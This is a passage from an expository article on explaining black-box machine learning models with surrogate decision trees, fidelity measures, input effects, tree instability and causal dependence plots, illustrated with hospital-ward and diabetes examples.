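where φⱼ is the clump's share of the population, μⱼᵢ and σⱼᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of feature i in that clump, and Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below z. It then draws each feature separately from the part of the clump's bell curve that lies between the limits.

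For example, suppose the patients form two equally large clumps, with mean ages of 40 and 70 and standard deviations of 10 years. A leaf contains everybody over 60. About 2.3% of the younger clump and 84.1% of the older one are over 60, so the algorithm takes 97% of its new patients for this leaf from the older clump.

An earlier method, born-again trees, also generates cases and labels them with the model, but it draws them from the whole population and discards those that do not reach the leaf. If one case in a hundred reaches a leaf, 1,000 usable cases require about 100,000 draws. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) gave both methods the same total number of samples and found that the born-again method ran short of new cases deep in the tree.

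### Choosing the next question

Step 4 needs a measure of how well a question separates the predictions. The algorithm uses Gini impurity, which is the probability that two cases drawn at random from a group (with replacement) have different predictions. It is 0 if all the predictions are the same and 0.5 if they are split evenly between two labels. For a group of cases that satisfy condition C, the impurity weighted by the group's size is

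H(C) = Pr(C) · (1 − Σ_y Pr(f(x) = y | C)²).

The gain from asking whether feature i is at most t is the resulting fall in impurity:

G(i, t) = H(all cases in the leaf) − H(xᵢ ≤ t) − H(xᵢ > t).

On the ward, the model predicts 1 for half of the patients, so the impurity before any split is 0.5. Splitting by infection gives two groups, each with 90% of its predictions the same. Each group has an impurity of 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18, so the gain is 0.32. Splitting by the marker leaves no impurity, for a gain of 0.5, so the algorithm chooses the marker. With the real outcomes as labels, the gains would be 0.18 for infection and about 0.12 for the marker, so the algorithm would choose infection.

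The published versions of the algorithm differ slightly in how they compare leaves. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Pr(C) is a share of the whole population, so the algorithm favours splits that affect many cases. A later version calculates shares within each leaf, so it can prioritise a leaf that few cases reach.

The procedure is greedy, meaning it picks the best next question without considering which questions might follow. Finding the best possible tree is an NP-complete problem, and no known algorithm solves every large example of such a problem quickly. Shikuri and Fujisawa (2025), in *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction*, note that most practical methods therefore rely on shortcuts, although faster computers have encouraged work on exact methods. Bastani and colleagues also prefer greedy trees for explanation, because the most informative question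 comes first.

### What the theorems guarantee

Bastani, Bastani and Kim, in *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, prove two theorems about the algorithm. Both refer to the exact greedy tree, T*, the tree the algorithm would grow if it knew every probability under P instead of estimating it from samples.

The first theorem covers a model f with d yes-or-no features and two possible predictions. It assumes that T* is "Δ-gapped": at every split the best feature's gain exceeds the second-best's by at least Δ, and in every leaf the more common prediction leads the other by at least Δ in probability. Then a tree T of depth d + 1, extracted using

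O(Δ⁻² · 2^(d+3) · log d · log δ⁻¹)

samples in total, gives the same prediction as f on every possible input, with probability at least 1 − δ. The O means that the formula holds up to a constant factor.

Depth here includes the leaf, so each path can contain d questions. A path never needs to repeat a question, because every input that reached the repeat would have the same answer. After d different questions, only one possible input is left, and the leaf can hold the model's prediction for it.

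An extracted tree may only list every input with its output. A full tree has 1,024 leaves for 10 binary features and more than a million for 20, and the number of samples needed also roughly doubles with each added feature. Bastani and colleagues found that people had difficulty with trees of more than 32 leaves.

The gap condition also rules out some simple models. Suppose two independent symptoms each affect half of the patients, and a model flags patients who have exactly one of them. Asking about either symptom alone splits the patients into two groups, each with half its members flagged. Both gains are 0, so the greedy procedure has no basis for choosing either question, although the two answers together determine the model's prediction.

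The second theorem allows continuous features such as age, and trees of any fixed depth D. It has three assumptions. The probability density of P is continuous and bounded, and is zero outside a bounded region. There are no ties for the best split or the best label anywhere in T*. Finally, the trees are complete, so every path has the full depth. Then for any ε and δ greater than 0, there is some number n such that a tree T extracted with n samples per node satisfies

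Pr(T(x) = T*(x)) ≥ 1 − ε for x drawn from P,

with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem does not specify how large n must be.

This guarantees that T will be close to T*, but T* may be far from f. For example, suppose a model flags patients whose temperature is above 39°C, who make up 10% of the ward, and those below 35°C, who make up 5%. A tree with one question can't describe this rule. The largest gain comes from splitting at 39°C, so T* flags the patients above 39°C and misses all those below 35°C. Generating more patients would only locate the 39°C cut-off more precisely. A second question would allow the tree to flag the patients below 35°C too.

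More samples therefore protect against overfitting but do not make up for a tree that is too small. They also cannot correct a poor estimate of P. If the mixture produces combinations of features that no real patient has, the algorithm may use questions on them. Bastani and colleagues list more flexible input distributions as future work.

### A test on diabetes risk

The main test used medical records from 578 patients of one healthcare provider. Bastani and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 70% of the patients and tested it on the rest. The forest predicted whether a patient would be diagnosed with type II diabetes at their latest visit, using 382 features: age, gender, 200 common diagnoses, 150 medications and 30 laboratory tests.

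They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the diagnosis above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5. The forest scored 0.84 and an ordinary decision tree 0.70, so replacing the forest with a readable tree would have made predictions considerably less accurate. Two other readable models came closer to the forest, with a rule list scoring 0.80 and a simple statistical formula 0.79.

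To extract a surrogate tree, the researchers generated 1,000 new patients per node. They measured the tree's fidelity to the forest by AUROC, using the forest's predictions as labels instead of the diagnoses. The extracted tree scored 0.94. They also tested an ordinary decision tree and a rule list; the better of the two scored 0.87 and the other 0.85. The extracted tree beat the ordinary tree at every size they tried, up to 16 leaves.

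The extracted tree appears less faithful to the forest under a different measure. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* reports a similar experiment, with the same number of patients, that measured fidelity by F1 score. This score combines the share of patients flagged by the tree whom the forest also flags with the share of patients flagged by the forest whom the tree also flags. The extracted tree scored 0.31, compared with 0.24 for the best alternative.

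A fidelity figure means little unless the measure is named, because a tree can score high on one measure and low on another when few patients are at high risk. Only 11.8% of these patients had diabetes. Suppose the forest and the tree each flag 20 of 174 test patients, but only 6 patients are flagged by both. They agree on 146 patients, or 84%, yet the F1 score is 0.3. A hospital that wanted to know why the forest flagged a particular patient would often find that the tree hadn't flagged that patient.

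The 2017 workshop paper gives another example of this problem. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a program that pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. Their tree chose the same action as the program 86.8% of the time, and an ordinary tree fitted to the program's choices did so 83.8% of the time. When each controlled the cart, the program earned a reward of 200, their tree 190, and the ordinary tree 35.6. The ordinary tree did much worse because some of its disagreements with the program came at moments when the wrong push lets the pole fall.

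Even a very small tree can expose a serious error. In the same paper, they trained forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately included the time until it returned as a feature, which a doctor could not know when making the prediction. They extracted a seven-node tree for each of ten random divisions of the data. The invalid feature appeared in all ten trees and was used for the first question in six.

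Weaker influences can drop out of a small tree. In forests that predicted students' grades, gender appeared in seven of ten extracted trees. In the other three forests, average predictions for male and female students still differed by between 0.11 and 0.32 points on a 20-point scale. (These figures are associations with the prediction, not input effects.)

### Whether people can read the tree

A reader can misinterpret the tree even if it matches the model perfectly. To test how well people understand extracted trees, Bastani and colleagues recruited 46 graduate students with some background in machine learning or data science. The students answered five questions about the diabetes tree and five similar questions about a rule list fitted to the same forest.

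A rule list is a chain of "if" and "else if" statements in which the first rule that applies decides the prediction. The study's list first classified patients under 41 as low-risk. It classified the remaining patients as high-risk if they took a certain pain medication and, if they didn't, as low-risk if they took an arthritis medication. Six more rules followed.

On average, the students were more accurate with the tree (p = 0.02), although it was much larger than the rule list. The clearest contrast came from a question about patients on arthritis medication, for whom only the first three rules matter. Many students kept applying later rules, and only 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on a similar question about the tree. The average difference over all five pairs of questions was smaller.

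The study tested whether people could read the tree but did not check their answers against the forest. It also used only one dataset, and its readers were unusually well trained. It therefore gives some reason to prefer trees to rule lists, but it cannot show that a doctor using the tree would correctly predict the forest's output.

One of the questions blurs the difference between a prediction and an outcome. It asks which patients a hospital should target, according to the tree, with a programme to reduce diabetes risk by helping smokers quit. Bastani and colleagues wanted to see whether students could find the group for which smoking was relevant in the tree. But the tree shows where recorded smoking status helps to match the forest's predictions, and quitting might prevent more diabetes in some other group.

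### Explaining the whole model or one prediction

The trees described so far are global surrogates, which approximate a model over the whole population. A local surrogate approximates it only near one case. The analyst generates cases similar to that one, labels them with the original model, and fits a simple model to the labeled cases. LIME, a widely used tool, and LORE, the tool from the loan example, both work this way. LORE fits a small tree to invented applicants who resemble the real one.

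The model described earlier flags temperatures above 39°C and below 35°C. To explain its prediction for a patient at 34.5°C, an analyst might generate patients between 33°C and 37°C. The resulting tree asks only whether the temperature is below 35°C, which is exactly right for all of these patients but would miss a fever above 39°C. The global tree with one question catches those fevers but misses the low temperatures. A reader who sees only the local tree cannot tell how far beyond 34.5°C it remains accurate. If the analyst had generated patients between 33°C and 41°C, the tree would have needed a second question.

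Fidelity can also vary within a global tree. State and colleagues define the fidelity of a leaf as the estimated probability that the model makes the same prediction as the leaf for cases that reach it. In the temperature example, the leaf for patients above 39 degrees has a fidelity of 100%. The other leaf has a fidelity of about 94%, and all of its errors are for the cold patients. For someone with a single case, the fidelity of each leaf would be more useful than an average for the tree.

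The better kind of tree depends on who is using it. Bastani and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked with predictive models or planned to. Some wanted explanations of individual predictions to catch bad data, such as readings from a sensor that had fallen off a patient. Most also thought a global explanation would be useful, especially for finding faults before a model goes into use. A data scientist at a food-delivery company described a model that predicted delays very well on past data but failed in a live trial because one of its features had been recorded after the delivery. A global tree would probably have revealed the problem sooner, because the feature would have looked suspiciously important. The three physicians who read the diabetes tree also noticed a suspicious pattern, which they traced to the way patients receive care.

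A few interviewees wanted to replace the original model with the extracted tree because they had to justify every decision to legal authorities. The tree's fidelity to the model would then no longer matter, and they would need to know how well the tree predicts real outcomes.

### Recent methods

There are now many ways to simplify a random forest, and the largest recent comparison found no overall winner. Mairhöfer and colleagues tested 12 methods on 67 real or standard datasets and 11 simulated problems. The Bastani algorithm was not among them. These are six of the methods:

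| Method | How it represents the forest | Where it did well |
|---|---|---|
| OC-CART | An ordinary tree fitted to the forest's predictions | A useful alternative for predicting labels |
| CTree | A similar tree that uses statistical tests to choose features and decide when to stop | A useful alternative for predicting labels |
| SLIM | A tree with a linear formula in each leaf instead of a fixed prediction | Best general performance for predicting numbers |
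| inTrees | An ordered list of rules taken from paths in the forest's own trees | Best overall for predicting labels on the standard datasets |
| MRT | The one tree in the forest that is most similar to the others | Closest to the forest's use of features in simulations with labels |
| ART | A new tree built to resemble the trees in the forest | Consistently the smallest explanations |

Ordinary decision trees have a known bias towards features with many possible cut-offs. Age has many and a yes-or-no feature has only one, so age is more likely to produce a large gain by chance. CTree avoids most of this bias by choosing the feature first and then the cut-off.

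Most importantly, the comparison found that the method that best matches a forest's predictions may not best match its use of features. On the ward, for example, a tree that splits only on infection gives the same prediction as the model for 90% of patients, although the model ignores infection. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that analysts should consider a surrogate's features and size as well as its fidelity. Comparing features is harder for a black box, where the analyst sees only the predictions, than for a random forest, whose trees anyone with access to the file can inspect.

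*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses trees to explain why a model's average prediction changes when the population changes, which is a narrower task than explaining the whole model. Suppose a lender's model gave employed applicants an average score of 0.80 last year and other applicants 0.30. Half of the applicants were employed, so the overall average was 0.55. This year 70% are employed, the group averages have risen to 0.82 and 0.32, and the overall average is 0.67.

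A tree with the single question "employed?" can account for 0.10 of this 0.12 rise, which comes from the larger share of employed applicants. The other 0.02, about 17% of the shift, comes from changes within the leaves, which the tree does not explain. If the tree has more questions, SHAPSHIFT divides the explained part among them using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every combination of the other factors.

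If the model is a random forest, SHAPSHIFT can examine each of its trees and choose the one that leaves the least unexplained. In a forest of 100 trees that predicted whether breast tumours were malignant, Bewley and colleagues found that the unexplained share ranged from 31.2% for the worst tree to 0.4% for the best. For other models, such as neural networks, their method grows a surrogate tree, choosing questions that make the unexplained share as small as possible. Such a tree may be a poor guide to individual predictions, because a leaf can contain both very high and very low scores without adding to the unexplained share, as long as their average stays the same.

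*REASONX* lets users query a decision tree that has already been extracted. State and colleagues translate each path into a set of linear constraints, such as "age is over 50 and income is below 900". Users can add their own constraints and leave some features unspecified. The introductory example is a tree that uses the room temperature and the warmth added by a heater to predict whether a cup of water is liquid. If the user specifies only that the room is at −10°C, *REASONX* can calculate that the water will be liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. It can also look for the smallest change to a case that would change the prediction, within limits the user sets.

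Answers computed from the extracted tree are exact for the tree but apply to the original model only where the two agree, as State and colleagues acknowledge. The smallest change that alters a prediction moves a case just across a boundary between leaves, where a small error in a cut-off is enough to make the tree and the model disagree. If an income of 901 would secure a loan according to the tree, the analyst can check this by running the original model on that applicant with that income before telling anyone.

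## What an approximate tree shows about the model

An input effect is the difference between a model's prediction for a case, f(x), and its prediction for the same case with one value edited, f(x′). When a surrogate tree splits on a feature, readers naturally infer that changing that feature would change the model's prediction. Analysts usually measure the tree's fidelity on recorded cases, or on invented cases that resemble them, so high fidelity is good evidence that the tree matches f(x) but may be poor evidence that it matches f(x′).

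### When the tree is exact

Suppose a tree T gives the same output as f for every possible combination of inputs. Then

T(x′) − T(x) = f(x′) − f(x)

for every case and every edit, so the tree gives every input effect correctly. The ward model has two yes-or-no inputs, which make only four combinations, so an analyst can check a tree completely by running the model four times.

Even in an exact tree, a split alone does not establish an input effect. For example, a tree could split first on infection and then, in both branches, on the marker, predicting 1 if the marker is positive and 0 if it is negative. This tree matches the ward model exactly, although the model ignores infection. To find the input effect of infection, a reader has to follow the same patient down both branches without changing the marker. Both paths end in the same prediction, so the effect is 0.

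An approximate tree can leave out a feature that the model uses, so a feature's absence from the tree, or from one patient's path, does not show that changing it would leave the prediction the same. In an exact tree, a feature that is never split on has no input effect for any patient. If a feature appears in an exact tree but not on a patient's path, changing it alone does not change the prediction, because the patient stays on the same path.

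An approximate tree can give a single input effect correctly if it matches the model at x and x′. If the model outputs numbers, the tree may not even need to match it there. For example, a tree whose output is always 0.1 too high still gives every input effect correctly.

### A tree fitted without the right column

Suppose an analyst fits a tree to the ward model's predictions using the infection column but not the marker column, perhaps because the laboratory keeps its results in a separate system. The analyst gets the earlier tree, which splits only on infection and agrees with the model for 90% of patients.

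If the analyst changes the infection entry for every patient and leaves the marker alone, the tree's prediction changes for all 1,000 patients and the model's changes for none. So although the tree gets only 10% of the original predictions wrong, it gets the input effect of infection wrong for every patient. After the edit, it agrees with the model only for the 100 patients whose infection status and marker did not match before.

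*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes the same problem in criminal justice. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race, a surrogate could match such a model fairly well using the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black".

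Rudin applies this argument to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not appear to be linear and may depend on race only through race's correlations with those two features. If a linear formula is too simple to capture how a score uses age, it can assign part of age's effect to race. A surrogate can therefore rely on a feature the model ignores, even when it also has the features the model uses. Rudin's argument leaves open whether COMPAS uses race, but it shows that ProPublica's formula could not settle the question.

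In their comparison of methods, Mairhöfer and colleagues simulated a task in which a forest had to recognise digits from noisy displays with irrelevant features added. An ordinary tree fitted to the real digits, without using the forest, matched the forest's predictions most closely. Two models that learn the same task from the same data will often agree, so agreement alone is weak evidence that one describes how the other works.

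This weakens Bastani and colleagues' argument that an expert who approves a model's extracted tree can be fairly confident in the model. They reason that if the tree is a good approximation, any serious bias or confounding in the model should show up in it. A doctor would probably approve the infection tree, since infection really does cause deterioration. But the model uses only the marker, so it would stop flagging infected patients if a new drug turned the marker negative without clearing the infection.

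### Two perfect trees that contradict each other

Suppose the laboratory improves its test until every infected patient has a positive marker and every uninfected patient has a negative one. A tree that splits on infection and a tree that splits on the marker now both match the model for every patient on the ward. But their predictions differ whenever only one of those two columns is edited. If a clerk changes an infected patient's marker to negative, the marker tree predicts 0 and the infection tree still predicts 1.

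More patients of the same kind would not help to choose between the trees. Both splits have the same gain, so the fitting program may choose one for an incidental reason, such as the order of the columns. The earlier question of whether the marker was a by-product or a toxin was similar, because one table fitted both accounts. The choice between trees is much easier to settle, because an analyst who can run the model only needs to try one invented patient with an infection and a negative marker. An auditor who has only a log of past predictions cannot do this.

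Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, but some nearly are. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) uses a breast-cancer dataset in which the average radius and average perimeter of the cell nuclei have a correlation of about 0.998. A tree could use either feature with almost no change in fidelity, whichever one the model relies on.

### How far the error can grow

There is a general limit on how much worse a tree can become after an edit. Let P be the distribution of cases on which the analyst measured fidelity, and Q the distribution of the same cases after the edit. Let D be the set of inputs on which the tree and the model disagree, and let e be its share of the original cases, P(D). Suppose the edit makes no input more than w times as common as before, so that Q(x) ≤ w · P(x) for every x. Adding up over the inputs in D gives

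Q(D) = Σ Q(x) ≤ w · Σ P(x) = w · e.

The tree and the model therefore disagree on at most w times e of the edited cases. With e = 0.05 and w = 10, the limit is 50%.

The error can reach this limit in the original ward, where the marker is wrong for one patient in ten. A tree that predicts 1 only for infected patients with a positive marker disagrees with the model only on uninfected patients with a positive marker. They make up 5% of the ward, so the tree's fidelity is 95%. If a clerk then enters a positive marker for everybody, all 500 uninfected patients fall into this group, and the tree disagrees with the model on half the ward.

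For an edit that gives everybody the same value v of one feature, w has a simple formula:

w = 1 / (the smallest probability of v given the other inputs).

Only 10% of uninfected patients have a positive marker, so w = 1/0.1 = 10. If the marker were independent of infection and positive in half of patients, w would be 2. The more accurately the other inputs predict a feature, the larger w can become.

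When the other inputs predict a feature perfectly, editing that feature creates combinations that never occurred in the data. P(x) is 0 for some edited cases, so no value of w satisfies the assumption and there is no bound for those cases. A tree with 100% fidelity on the recorded patients may be wrong about every one of these edited cases, as one of the two perfect trees was. The same problem occurs when removing a confounder's influence from observational data.

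An input effect can be wrong only if the tree and the model disagree about the original case or the edited case. If they disagree on a share e of the original cases, and editing makes any combination of inputs at most w times as common, the share of wrong effects is at most e + w · e. For the tree that split only on infection, e was 0.1. Reversing every infection entry makes some combinations nine times as common, so the limit is 0.1 + 9 · 0.1 = 1, and that tree did get every effect wrong.

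These limits describe the worst case. If the clerk had entered a *negative* marker for every patient, the tree that was wrong about half the ward would have matched the model on all of them. We can't tell from the tree's 95% fidelity which edits are safe.

Burger gives a related formula, in which overall disagreement is the average of the disagreement in each input region, weighted by the region's share of cases. In one experiment, Burger fitted simple formulas to a neural network's predictions around 50 chosen points. The average squared difference between the formulas' probabilities and the network's was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the chosen points. Only 4.3% of the test cases were that close, so they had little influence on the average. The experiment did not use trees, but the same weighting applies to them.

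### Inventing cases to separate the features

The bound also shows why it helps to fit trees to artificial inputs. Suppose infection and marker always match on the real ward, and an analyst invents patients by tossing a separate coin for each column. The two columns then differ for half of the invented patients. The infection tree agrees with the model for only 50% of patients and the marker tree for 100%, so the fitting procedure chooses the marker tree. In this invented population, w is 2 for any edit that sets one column to a fixed value, so a tree with 95% fidelity could be wrong about at most 10% of the edited cases.

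Most methods stay closer to the real data than this. The Bastani algorithm makes features independent only within each cluster of cases. If the infected patients form one cluster and the uninfected patients another, few of the invented patients will have mismatched columns. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, start from recorded cases and add random noise. In their tests on real data, a categorical feature moved to a neighbouring category with probability 1/7. If this happened independently to the ward's two columns, they would differ in 2 · (1/7) · (6/7), or about 24%, of the invented patients, which would be enough to favour the marker.

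The drawback is that the analyst is now running the model on cases where training did not constrain its output. If infection and marker always matched in the training data, at least four rules would have fitted that data equally well: flag patients with the infection, with the marker, with either, or with both. The model's output for a mismatched patient then depends on details of the training procedure, and a retrained model might give a different one. A tree fitted to these outputs can describe the current model correctly, but it may use some of its few splits on patients who do not exist.

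Burger measured how often this happens with the breast-cancer data. An invented case counted as unusual if it was further from its nearest recorded neighbours than about 90% of real cases are from theirs. Adding independent noise to radius and perimeter made 66.4% of the invented cases unusual, compared with 11.7% when the noise preserved their correlation. For radius and texture, whose correlation is only 0.31, both figures were about 7%.

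Invented cases can be impossible even when they preserve the correlations in the data. When Burger added noise to US census records, about 73% of the invented people had impossible values, whether or not the noise preserved the correlations. Most of these values were negative capital gains or capital losses. Someone with no gains or losses has zero for both, so symmetrical noise makes each figure negative half the time and at least one negative 75% of the time. Resampling whole records of similar people avoided impossible values, but it cannot produce new combinations, so it could not separate two features that always match.

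Whether unrealistic cases are acceptable depends on what the analyst wants to know. An engineer testing how the program responds to typing errors should include mismatched records, because typing errors produce them. A doctor who wants to know what the program predicts for actual patients would learn little from records that combine a large radius with a small perimeter.

### Trees that change from one sample to the next

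If two questions have almost the same gain, a new random sample can reverse their ranking. The tree then splits on a different feature, and the questions below that split may all change.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained one forest on each of eight datasets, then fitted 100 trees to each forest, using new artificial cases each time. In the first version, they drew the cases once per tree, nine times as many as in the training data. In the second, they generated up to 500,000 cases for each split. These are the results for five of the datasets, counting two trees as the same only if all their features and cut-offs matched:

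| Dataset | Different trees out of 100, fixed sample | Different trees out of 100, up to 500,000 cases per split | Copies of the commonest tree in the second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Climate simulations | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |

With the fixed sample, nearly every run produced a new tree for most datasets, even though the forest never changed. The fidelity figures did not reflect this, since both kinds of tree matched the forest about equally well. However, the count of different trees includes those that split on the same features at slightly different cut-offs, so it overstates how often a reader would get a different list of important features.

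The second version uses a statistical test to decide how many cases to generate. At each split, the test estimates the probability, for each other question, that a new sample would rank it above the current best one. If the sum of these probabilities is above a chosen limit, the program generates more cases and repeats the test. Random error in the gains shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a gap half as large between two questions takes four times as many cases. The program sets a maximum number of cases because more data would never resolve an exact tie.

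Small uncertainties also add up. A tree with six layers can have 31 splits, and if each had an independent 95% chance of being the same when the tree was rebuilt, the whole tree would be the same only about 20% of the time (0.95³¹ ≈ 0.2). Questions near the top are usually more reliable. In an earlier study of the depression data, *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation*, Zhou and Hooker (2016) generated up to a million cases per split. All 100 trees had the same first two layers of questions, but by the fifth layer there were 10 different trees, the most common of which appeared 68 times.

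As another remedy, *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) proposes repeating the search for the best split many times at each point and keeping the split that ranks best most often.

Linear approximations have the same problem. Burger explained a forest's predictions for 250 people in the census data by fitting a linear formula around each person. Drawing a second sample in the same way changed the most important feature for 8% of them. Shuffling every column, which breaks the correlations between features, changed it for 20.4%, although the formulas' average disagreement with the forest rose only from 0.0064 to 0.0066.

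The forest stays fixed, so the effects of its inputs on its predictions do too. If two trees imply different effects for the same edit, at least one of them is wrong. But two trees that look different may imply the same effects, since splitting on infection and then the marker can give the same predictions as splitting in the opposite order. Comparing the trees' predictions for edited cases is therefore better than comparing their diagrams.

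A stable tree can also be wrong. If infection is the only column available, the procedure will always choose it and the tree will always misstate its input effect, even with more generated cases. Zhou and colleagues also did not test how much the trees would change if they retrained the forest on new data.

How much stability matters depends on how the tree is used. Zhou and colleagues point out that if a tree replaces the model, it explains its own decisions even if chance partly determined its structure. Reproducibility becomes essential when people use the tree to learn about another model.

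### Whether an approximation can explain

Critics and defenders of surrogates agree that surrogates are inaccurate, but disagree about whether this prevents them from explaining a model. Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong" because a surrogate that matched the original model everywhere could replace it. Rudin adds that a surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are cannot trust the surrogate or the model. Rudin would therefore call surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. For important decisions, Rudin recommends using a model that people can read without a surrogate.

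The ward example supports this argument only in part. A one-question tree about the marker is not wrong at all, although Rudin could fairly reply that the hospital should then use the tree and discard the model. The 10% error rate is also a poor guide to whether a surrogate's causal claims are correct. A surrogate with that rate may be wrong about every input effect of a feature or, if its errors fall elsewhere, about none. The point about features is a stronger objection, because the infection tree fails as an account of the model even for the 900 patients whose predictions it gets right.

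In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) compare surrogates to scientific models. Newtonian physics fails at very large and very small scales, but it is accurate enough for most engineering, and engineers can rely on it because they know roughly where it fails. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that people who receive a surrogate seldom know where it fails, so an approximation that is reliable near one case may mislead them about the rest of the model. They accept that a surrogate can answer "what if" questions within the range where it is accurate, provided someone has tested and documented that range.

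To support a causal claim about the model, the range of cases for which the tree's accuracy has been documented must include cases with edited inputs. Testing the tree on a ward's patients does not show that it is accurate for an uninfected patient whose marker a clerk has changed to positive, unless the test included enough such patients.

Páez defends surrogates by judging them on a practical test of understanding instead of on whether they are true. Science uses many simplified models that are false in detail, and a surrogate only needs to be "true enough" for its purpose. Páez adopts the view that understanding a system means being able to use what one knows about it, for example to work out correctly what would happen if something were different. Páez thinks decision trees suit this well, because a reader can follow a branch that the actual case did not take. Whether a surrogate is "causal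 enough" depends on the user, because some users can tolerate more spurious correlations than others.

This defence works against the claim that any inaccuracy disqualifies a surrogate. A tree that flags fevers above 39°C is useful for questions about fever even if the model also flags very low temperatures. But requiring correct "what if" answers is stricter than requiring fidelity. Someone who follows the other branch of the infection tree gets the wrong answer for every patient, so by that standard the tree does not help them understand how the model uses its inputs. It could still help a nurse guess which patients the model has flagged.

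Páez prefers surrogates to single counterfactuals partly because small changes to a case can produce drastically different counterfactuals. Surrogate trees showed a similar weakness, since new random samples from the same forest often produced different trees. Counterfactuals also have an advantage over surrogates because, as Mittelstadt and colleagues note, a program can compute them exactly from the original model. However, each counterfactual covers only one alternative.

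The more recent *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) makes fewer claims about the model. It draws on constructive empiricism, a philosophy of science in which a good theory has to fit everything observed but need not describe hidden causes correctly. The surrogate must match the model on every recorded observation and is updated whenever a new one contradicts it. The paper does not claim that the surrogate reveals the model's hidden reasoning or that it will be right about untried inputs.

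Both of the contradictory trees on the perfectly matched ward meet this requirement, so meeting it does not by itself justify a claim about an edit. The updating rule is more helpful, because once someone runs the model on an infected patient with a negative marker, the result becomes part of the record and the infection tree no longer qualifies. The surrogate is then right about every edit someone has tried, but its predictions for other edits remain conjectures.

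## Explaining a prediction when the features affect one another

An input effect doesn't show how the prediction would respond if the feature changed in the real world. On the ward, curing a patient's infection can turn the marker negative and so change the prediction, even though editing the infection column alone never changes it. To work out the effect of a cure, an analyst needs both the model and a causal graph of the features.

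### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one input. To draw one for age, an analyst enters 20 as the age of every patient in a table, leaves the other columns alone, runs the model on every row and averages the predictions. Repeating this for other ages gives a curve. If the table has m rows and rᵢ stands for the other entries in row i, the height of the curve at age v is

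PD(v) = (1/m) · Σᵢ f(v, rᵢ).

The difference in height between ages u and v is

PD(v) − PD(u) = (1/m) · Σᵢ [f(v, rᵢ) − f(u, rᵢ)].

Each term in the sum is the input effect of changing one patient's recorded age from u to v, so the plot shows average input effects. For the ward model, the plot for the marker rises from 0 to 1, and the plot for infection is flat at 0.5.

An average can hide opposite effects. The earlier model flags patients who have exactly one of two independent symptoms, each of which affects half of the patients. The partial dependence plot for either symptom is flat at 0.5, although changing the symptom changes every patient's prediction. An individual conditional expectation plot avoids this problem by drawing a separate line for each patient. Here, half of the lines would rise from 0 to 1 and the other half would fall from 1 to 0.

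Both kinds of plot hold the other inputs fixed, even when that is impossible in reality. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) gives the example of population, GDP and GDP per capita, where changing any one must change at least one of the others. The plots also describe only the model, so reading them as descriptions of the real outcome requires further causal assumptions.

### Letting the other features respond

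Loftus and colleagues propose plots in which the other features respond to the change. Their main example has three quantities: parental income P, school funding F, and the average starting salary of a school's graduates, S. Income affects funding, and both affect salary:

- P := a number spread evenly between 0 and 1.5
- F := 2P³ + noise
- S := F − P² + noise

In this invented example, income (P) lowers salaries directly but raises them through funding. Raising P from 0 to 1.5 while holding funding fixed lowers the salary by 1.5² = 2.25. If funding changes with income, funding rises by 2 · 1.5³ = 6.75, and the salary rises by 4.5 overall.

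Those figures are effects on the outcome. A Causal Dependence Plot shows the corresponding effects on a learned model that predicts S from P and F. It takes four steps to find one point on the plot for total effects:

1. Take a recorded case and work out its noise. If income is 1 and funding is 2.1, the equation for F gives 2 before noise, so the noise is 0.1.
2. Set income to a new value, such as 0.5.
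3. Recalculate the features that income influences, keeping the same noise. Funding becomes 2 · 0.5³ + 0.1 = 0.35.
4. Run the learned model on the new values.

Repeating this for many incomes gives a curve for each case, and averaging the curves gives the overall plot. Skipping step 3 gives the plot for direct effects, which Loftus and colleagues prove is identical to the partial dependence plot.

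The two plots can lead to opposite conclusions. A linear model trained on plenty of data from these equations would be close to 0.80F − 0.68P plus a constant. In the case above, cutting income from 1 to 0.5 raises the prediction by 0.34 if funding stays fixed. But the cut also reduces funding by 1.75, which lowers the prediction by 1.40, so the total effect is −1.06. The plot of total effects is curved, even though the model is linear, because funding depends on the cube of income.

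A good causal model of the features does not correct mistakes in the learned model. When Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest on the same data, the plot accurately showed that the forest's predictions rose with income at fixed funding, whereas true salaries fall. Income and funding rise together in the data, so a forest can predict salaries well even when part of funding's effect appears in its predictions as an effect of income.

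The method needs equations for the features but not for the outcome. If the analyst is unsure of the causal graph, they can draw the plot under each plausible version. If income does not affect funding, for example, step 3 changes nothing, and cutting income to 0.5 raises the linear model's prediction by 0.34 instead of lowering it by 1.06. Loftus and colleagues shade the area between the curves from the two graphs to show how much the plot depends on the arrow from income to funding.

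### Shapley values for one patient

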